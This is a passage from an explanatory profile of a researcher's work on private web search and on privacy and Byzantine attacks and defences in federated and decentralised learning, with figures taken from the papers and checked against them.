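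SimAttack (2016), by Petit, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, makes this guess automatically. It compares the words of an anonymous query with every past query of each known user. For example, "knee surgery Lyon" and "knee surgery cost" share two words out of three, so their similarity is 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack then combines each user's scores, giving more weight to the closest matches. It names a user only if that user alone has the highest combined score and the score is above 0.5.

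X-Search (2017) hides both the sender and the query. The user sends the query to a proxy, a server that deals with the search engine on the user's behalf. A program inside a TEE on the proxy uses the word OR to join the query to several past queries from other users, and sends them all to the engine. When the results come back, the program discards those that don't contain the user's words. The TEE hides all this from the proxy's owner. PEAS, an earlier system from Lyon, instead needed two servers whose operators would never share what they knew.

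Bundling queries with decoys makes the search results worse, however. *CYCLOSA* (Pires, Goltzsche and colleagues, 2018), which Ben Mokhtar co-authored, reports that with three decoys per query, about 65 per cent of the results left after filtering belonged to the real query, and users got about 70 per cent of the results they should have had. A single proxy also sends so many queries that search engines block it as a suspected robot.

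CYCLOSA removes the central proxy. Every user installs a browser extension, and each user's computer forwards queries for the others. The extension first sets the number of decoys for each query. A query on a subject the user has marked as sensitive, such as health or religion, gets the maximum, which was seven in the tests. Any other query gets more decoys the more it resembles the user's past searches.

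With seven decoys, the extension picks eight other computers at random and sends one query to each. Seven of these are other users' old queries, and one is the user's real query. Each computer handles its query inside a TEE and sends it to the search engine. The extension keeps only the answer to the real query, so the user gets the same results that a direct search would have given.

Pires and colleagues tested this on searches that AOL released in 2006 under pseudonyms. They took 198 very active users who had each made at least one sensitive search. Two thirds of the queries, about 488 per user, served as the attacker's knowledge, and SimAttack tried to identify the rest:

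| System | Protection | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GooPIR | decoys only | 50% |
| TrackMeNot | decoys only | 45% |
| Tor | hidden sender only | 36% |
| X-Search | both | 6% |
| CYCLOSA | both | 4% |

In the first two rows, the search engine can already identify the user, so the attack only has to pick out the real queries. Nearly all the gain comes from combining the two protections. CYCLOSA did only slightly better than X-Search, but it used fewer decoys. A quarter of its queries needed no decoys, and 35 per cent needed all seven.

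Its detector for sensitive subjects found 85 per cent of the sensitive queries when the team tested it on searches about sex, so about one in seven could go out with too few decoys. The team also acknowledged that a query the engine has never seen before is probably real, because all decoys except the starter set of popular searches are old queries. The system still hides the sender, but that protection alone left 36 per cent of queries identifiable in the test.

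CYCLOSA was fast enough for ordinary use. Its median delay was 0.9 seconds with three decoys and 1.2 seconds with seven. The comparison with Tor is less reliable, because the paper reports a median of 62 seconds for Tor, about 70 times as long as CYCLOSA's, but elsewhere says CYCLOSA was 13 times faster on average. The team also simulated the 100 most active AOL users to test whether search engines would block the system. X-Search's proxy would have sent 10,500 requests an hour, while no CYCLOSA computer would have sent more than 94.

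The tests used three months of AOL queries from 2006, typed by people who were not using CYCLOSA and had no reason to think about decoys. A real search engine has to match queries against far more users, which is harder, but it may also have years of history on each of them. The percentages are a fair way to rank the six systems, but a poor estimate of how many people a search engine could identify today.

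CYCLOSA's protection also depends on Intel, whose SGX provides the TEE. Before one CYCLOSA computer trusts another, an Intel service has to confirm that the processor is genuine. Pires and colleagues assumed that SGX had no bugs or back doors. They also excluded side-channel attacks, in which the machine's owner infers secrets from clues such as which parts of memory a program uses. They did cite two such attacks on SGX, from 2015 and 2016. In August 2018, a month after the team presented CYCLOSA, other researchers disclosed Foreshadow, an attack that could read data inside SGX. Intel issued fixes, but the owner of a relay could have used an unpatched machine to read strangers' searches.

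The team also expected Intel to put SGX in all its main future Core processors, the kind found in home computers. Intel dropped it from that range starting with the eleventh generation, so a browser extension that relies on SGX can't run on most new PCs. X-Search is less affected because only its proxy needs SGX, which Intel still offers on server processors.

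## Attacks and defences in federated and decentralised learning

Ben Mokhtar currently researches machine learning that leaves personal data on people's devices. In her slides for a February 2025 talk, *Open Challenged in Decentralized (edge) AI*, she gave Google's Android keyboard, from 2016, as an early use of federated learning and mentioned hospitals among real deployments.

Model updates can still reveal the data used to compute them. A film recommender, for example, learns to give higher scores to films the user liked. Whoever receives the newly trained model can guess from its scores what the user has watched.

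The standard test for this kind of leak is membership inference, which means determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Attackers usually look at the model's confidence, which tends to be higher for examples it was trained on. If a diagnosis model has 98 per cent confidence in its result for one patient's scan and only 60 per cent for similar scans, its training data probably included that patient's scan. This matters when membership is itself a secret, for example if everyone in the training data had the same disease. Other attacks try to reconstruct the data or infer their general properties.

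Her group first used federated learning to protect users' privacy. EDEN (2021), from Besma Khalfoun's doctoral work, helps a phone choose how to disguise its owner's movements before sharing them. Earlier systems typically needed a trusted server with access to the raw location data. With EDEN, the phones train a shared model of the re-identification risk, and each makes the choice itself.

*Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) describes GradSec, which protects federated learning by running the most revealing layers of a model inside TrustZone, where the device's owner can't read them. The team ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. It made membership inference and data reconstruction less successful at the same time, while using 30 per cent less protected memory and 8 per cent less processor time than DarkneTZ, an earlier TrustZone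 system. The savings come from protecting only the layers at the two ends of the model.

Like CYCLOSA, GradSec depends on the security of its hardware. Touat, Nicolas and colleagues, including Ben Mokhtar, criticised the approach in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) for its hardware demands and exposure to side-channel attacks. The group's more recent work relies less on special processors.

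### Finding people with the same interests

A company or a government may care less about one record than about who belongs to a certain group. Belal, Maouche, Ben Mokhtar and Anthony Simonet-Boulogne of iExec designed an attack that finds such groups. They described it in *Inferring Communities of Interest in Collaborative Learning-based Recommender Systems* (2023) and presented it at the ICDCS conference in 2025.

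The attacker follows the protocol and studies the models it receives. It starts with a list of items, such as clinics or political videos, which anyone can compile from a public catalogue. It checks how strongly each user's model recommends those items and picks the users with the highest scores. Because a model's scores also depend on how far its training has progressed, the attacker keeps a running average of each user's models instead of using only the latest one.

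In one trial using Foursquare check-ins from New York, the server of a federated recommender searched for users who often visited medical places. It found three for whom such places made up at least 68 per cent of daily visits, compared with 6.7 per cent for all users. It could also estimate which hospitals they visited.

For the main tests, the team used each user's history in turn as the list of items. The attacker had to name the 50 users whose histories overlapped most with the list, and its accuracy is the share it got right. The team tested both a federated system, in which the server is the attacker, and gossip learning, a form of decentralised learning in which devices send their models to a few neighbours that change over time. The results below are for a common recommendation model called GMF, and the gossip column is for random choice of neighbours:

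| Dataset | Users | Random guess | Federated server | One gossip participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 943 | 5.3% | 57.4% | 14.6% |
| Foursquare (places) | 1,083 | 4.6% | 44.9% | 7.1% |
| Gowalla (places) | 718 | 7.0% | 57.3% | 11.0% |

The guessing rates in the table are 50 divided by the number of users, the team's own formula. Belal and colleagues printed lower rates for the last two datasets, 3.6 and 5 per cent, and concluded that the server did more than ten times better than chance. With the table's rates, it did eight to eleven times better, which is still a serious leak. The correction matters more for gossip learning, where it reduces the attacker's advantage on the two place datasets to about one and a half times chance. With another recommendation model, PRME, the gossip attacker on Gowalla did no better than guessing. PRME also leaked less to a federated server,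 which reached 32 per cent on Gowalla and 18 per cent on Foursquare.

A gossip participant sees fewer models than a server does, and those models come from different stages of training. If a fifth of the participants pool what they see, their accuracy on MovieLens rises to 45 per cent, still below the server's 57 per cent. Most of that gain comes from the running average; without it, they reach only 17.6 per cent.

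Membership inference can also find groups, by counting how many of the listed items each user seems to have trained on. It scored 36 per cent on MovieLens, while the new attack, which only has to detect that a user would like an item, scored 57 per cent. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), a survey, notes that many attacks on federated learning need extra data or assumptions that may not hold for recommenders. The new attack's requirement, a list of items from a catalogue, is modest by comparison.

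The team tried two defences. With one, "Share less", the part of the model that describes the user stays on the device. This lowered the server's attack accuracy on MovieLens from 57.4 to 39.4 per cent. It made little difference against a single gossip participant and sometimes helped that attacker slightly, but it cut the large colluding group's accuracy from 45 to 16 per cent.

The other defence adds noise during training to achieve differential privacy. A setting called ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. The limit is roughly a factor of e^ε, which is 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10. Even at ε = 1,000, which is too high to give a useful guarantee, the gossip recommender's quality on MovieLens fell by more than half, and the attacker still did twice as well as chance.

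Belal and colleagues did not test secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of all updates to the server. They acknowledged that it works against their attack and suits federated learning but is hard to adapt to gossip learning. The high figures for the federated server therefore apply to systems without secure aggregation. A federated system that uses it could well be safer than a gossip system.

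### How mixing hides a device's data

The same uncertainty affects the wider debate about whether decentralised learning leaks less than federated learning. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso argued in 2023 that decentralised learning is at least as vulnerable, while Ji and colleagues concluded that federated learning is more vulnerable. Touat and colleagues objected that both papers studied networks with fixed connections. They also thought some attackers in the Pasquini paper were unrealistically strong, such as one whose victims have no honest neighbours within two steps.

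Their own experiments varied how machines exchange models. A model carries the strongest trace of a machine's data just after it has been trained on that data, and averaging it with other machines' models dilutes the trace. The team called this dilution "mixing" and tested whether more mixing led to less leakage.

They simulated 150 machines, or 60 for the hardest dataset. Three datasets contained small images and one contained shopping records. The simulated attacker saw every machine's model at regular intervals and used membership inference on each. It set its confidence threshold using the victim's own training data, which no real attacker would have. The results are therefore an upper limit for attacks of this type.

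The clearest difference was between fixed neighbours and neighbours that changed at random. With two neighbours per machine, the results across the four datasets were:

| | Fixed neighbours | Changing neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of the learned models | 15.8–76.4% | 30.4–80.9% |
| Accuracy of the attack | 72.0–98.8% | 67.0–94.6% |
| Training records found with 1% false alarms | 2.0–91.8% | 2.0–20.3% |

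Random guessing would give an attack accuracy of 50 per cent, so changing neighbours still left a lot of leakage. The last row matters more to an individual, because an attacker with few false positives can be confident about the records it identifies. The worst figure in that row fell from 92 to 20 per cent.

A simplified calculation explains the effect. Suppose the machines only average their models with their neighbours' and do no training. The gap between their models and the overall average then shrinks each round:

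gap after the round ≤ λ₂ × gap before it

The number λ₂ depends on which machines are connected, and a smaller value means faster mixing. It is 1/3 for a ring of four machines and about 0.9994 for a ring of 150. In the larger ring, 94 per cent of the gap can remain after 100 rounds. Changing each machine's neighbours at random lets a model reach distant parts of the network much sooner.

Machines with two fixed neighbours each can only form one ring or several separate rings, which is about the slowest possible arrangement. The table therefore shows the case where changing neighbours helps most. The advantage shrinks as machines get more neighbours, but it doesn't disappear. Ten changing neighbours worked about as well as 25 fixed ones, with 40% as many messages.

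The team also proposed an exchange rule called SAMO, under which a machine collects several models, averages them once and sends the result to all its neighbours. With five neighbours, the best models reached 35 to 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 30 to 83 per cent under the usual rule. The attack's accuracy was only about one point lower. SAMO therefore gives better models for roughly the same leakage, but it requires more messages.

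How the data are spread can matter as much as the network. When the team gave each machine a very uneven mix of shopping records, the models' best accuracy fell from 77 to 52 per cent and the attack became more successful throughout training. Changing neighbours helped but did not make up for the uneven data. This is discouraging for real use, because people's shopping, photos and journeys are not evenly spread. The team also found that models which memorise their data early keep leaking information about them, even if they later generalise better.

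All the models were small, with 124,000 to 1.3 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the percentages are a poor guide to language models with billions of parameters. The comparisons between networks are still convincing because the attacker and the data stayed the same. The study shows how to make decentralised learning leak less, but it doesn't show whether decentralised learning leaks more than federated learning, because the team didn't run a federated system for comparison.

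### Rejecting bad updates without reading good ones

A participant can also sabotage the model by sending a harmful update. Suppose five devices send values for one parameter, and the honest ones send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 while a Byzantine one sends 100. The average is 20.8, which ruins the model. The median, the middle value, is 1.0. Finding the median normally means comparing the values, but confidentiality requires that nobody see them. Secure aggregation hides the values and reveals only their sum, so the 100 still distorts the average.

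The conflict gets worse when every device adds noise to its own update to protect privacy, because the values from honest devices then spread out and a harmful value is harder to detect among them.

Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *Giskard*, offer a way around this that needs no central server. Ben Mokhtar and Maouche are the other two members of the team. Giskard finds the median by asking yes-or-no questions. For each parameter, one round works as follows:

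1. A small committee of devices, the root committee, announces a test value.
2. Each device answers 1 if its own value is at or below the test value and 0 if it is above. It splits the answer into coded pieces and sends them to the members of another committee, none of whom can read the answer alone.
3. That committee checks that the answer is 0 or 1 without decoding it, and replaces anything else with 0. It then adds up the answers, still in coded form.
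4. Committees pass these totals up a tree to the root committee, which adds noise and decodes only the noisy total.
5. If more than half the devices answered 1, the median is at or below the test value, so the next test value is lower. Otherwise it is higher.

Each round halves the range, so ten rounds are enough to locate a value between −1 and 1 to within 0.002. A Byzantine device that reports falsely can change the total by at most one. If 24 of 100 devices report falsely, the result is still within about 1.7 standard deviations of the honest average, not counting the noise. The guarantee for the whole protocol requires that fewer than a quarter of the devices are Byzantine, that the attacker chose them before the protocol began, and that messages arrive within a known time.

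The tree spreads the work across devices, whereas earlier designs had every device communicate with every other or one committee process all the answers. When a tenth of the devices are Byzantine, going from a thousand devices to a million multiplies the traffic of Giskard's busiest device by 5, compared with 572 for the single-committee design. When 1 per cent of a million devices are Byzantine, Giskard's busiest device handles 722 times less data than a member of the single committee.

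These figures are calculated from the number of messages in the team's code, not measured on a running network. With a million devices, a tenth of them Byzantine, the busiest device would send and receive 1.99 terabytes for a single parameter, which would take more than four hours at one gigabit per second. The amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and even the smallest model in the mixing study had 124,000. Giskard needs far less communication than its rivals at this scale, but phones still couldn't train a useful model with it.

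The team tested accuracy separately and without the cryptography. They used 100 devices, of which 25 were Byzantine, one more than the protocol allows. The attackers could see every honest update, which Giskard would prevent, so this was a hard test. The table gives the model's best accuracy under one attack, known as Fall of Empires:

| Dataset | Data across devices | Giskard's median | Trimmed mean | CAF |
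|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | nearly even | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| MNIST (digits) | very uneven | 18% | 47% | 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | nearly even | 77% | 78% | 82% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | very uneven | 15% | 33% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | nearly even | 57% | 48% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | very uneven | 11% | 11% | 29% |

The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. CAF is a more elaborate filter, which Touat and colleagues consider too computationally demanding to run on coded data. Each dataset has ten classes, so blind guessing is right about 10 per cent of the time. Giskard's median therefore learned almost nothing under this attack on very uneven data. Honest devices' updates differ so much there that the middle value represents hardly any of them.

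Giskard did much better in a test with noise. The team simulated 11,850 devices learning to read handwriting, 24 per cent of them Byzantine, with moderately uneven data. Giskard adds noise once, to the total, while the rival methods had each device add its own. At equal privacy settings, Giskard was more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and noise level. Under Fall of Empires with ε = 100, it reached 63 per cent accuracy, against 16 for CAF. But ε = 100 gives very weak privacy, and in the paper on communities of interest, Belal and colleagues called it equivalent to no formal guarantee. At the more relevant ε = 10, Giskard stayed near 91 per cent under a simpler attack that reverses the updates, about 56 points ahead of its rivals.

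### The case for decentralising

Ben Mokhtar spoke twice in 2025 to the International Federation for Information Processing's Working Group 10.4 on dependable computing. She ended her slides with the view that online services are too centralised. In the February version, she wrote, "There will be no decentralized services without decentralized learning". Search engines, social networks and online shops depend on models trained on their users' data, so in her view a service that gives up its central server needs another way to train its models.

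She made a similar argument in the abstract of a keynote for the SRDS conference, on SRDS's *Keynotes* page. The abstract cites two promises of Web 3.0, a movement to rebuild web services without central operators. Users would regain control over their data, and a few companies would no longer hold most of the decision-making power. She argued that federated learning falls short because it still combines the updates centrally. The titles of two keynotes in April 2025 fit the same line of research. dblp's *15th CLOSER 2025* (2025) lists her "Decentralised Machine Learning As an Enabler of Decentralised Online Services", and EDCC's *Technical Programme* (2025) lists her "Towards dependable and secure decentralized machine learning".

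Whoever runs a federated server chooses what the model learns and how, even if secure aggregation hides every update. A decentralised system could be worth having for people who object to that control, even if it leaked more private information.

REDEEM, the French project on decentralised AI that Ben Mokhtar has represented in public, relies more on the privacy benefits of decentralised learning. It helped to fund all three of the recent studies. REDEEM's *Resilient, Decentralized, and Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* presents decentralised learning as a response to the privacy, robustness and scaling problems of central data collection. In the abstract of a talk on the project, *Federated and decentralized Learning*, Gouy-Pailler (2025) claimed that federated and decentralised learning support "data minimization by design". That is true of the raw data, but the attack on recommenders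 found people with shared interests without any raw data. REDEEM does plan work on attacks, including encryption and defences against Byzantine and selfish participants. LIRIS's *Thesis of Mohamed Chaalal*, the summary of a doctoral project that Ben Mokhtar has supervised since April 2025, credits decentralised learning with better privacy but also calls for new protocols that can withstand privacy threats.

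Her slides are more cautious than the project's page. In the June version, *Open Challenged in Decentralized (edge) AI* (2025), she listed the threats to both kinds of learning and wrote that "handling these threats all together is very challenging". She closed both talks with open questions, including whether decentralisation increases or reduces the attack surface (the ways an attacker can get at a system).

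Her own papers contain evidence for both answers. In the recommender tests, a single curious neighbour learned much less than a server. A year after the talks, Touat and colleagues warned in the Giskard paper that direct access to other participants' updates may allow stronger attacks than in federated learning. The answer depends on how many participants collude, whether they only watch or also interfere, and whether the federated system uses secure aggregation.

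She also asked whether privacy and resilience to Byzantine participants are compatible. Giskard shows that they can be, in theory, when the data are fairly even and fewer than a quarter of the devices are Byzantine. Its overhead is the main obstacle to using it, and the team plans to look next for proofs that need fewer messages.
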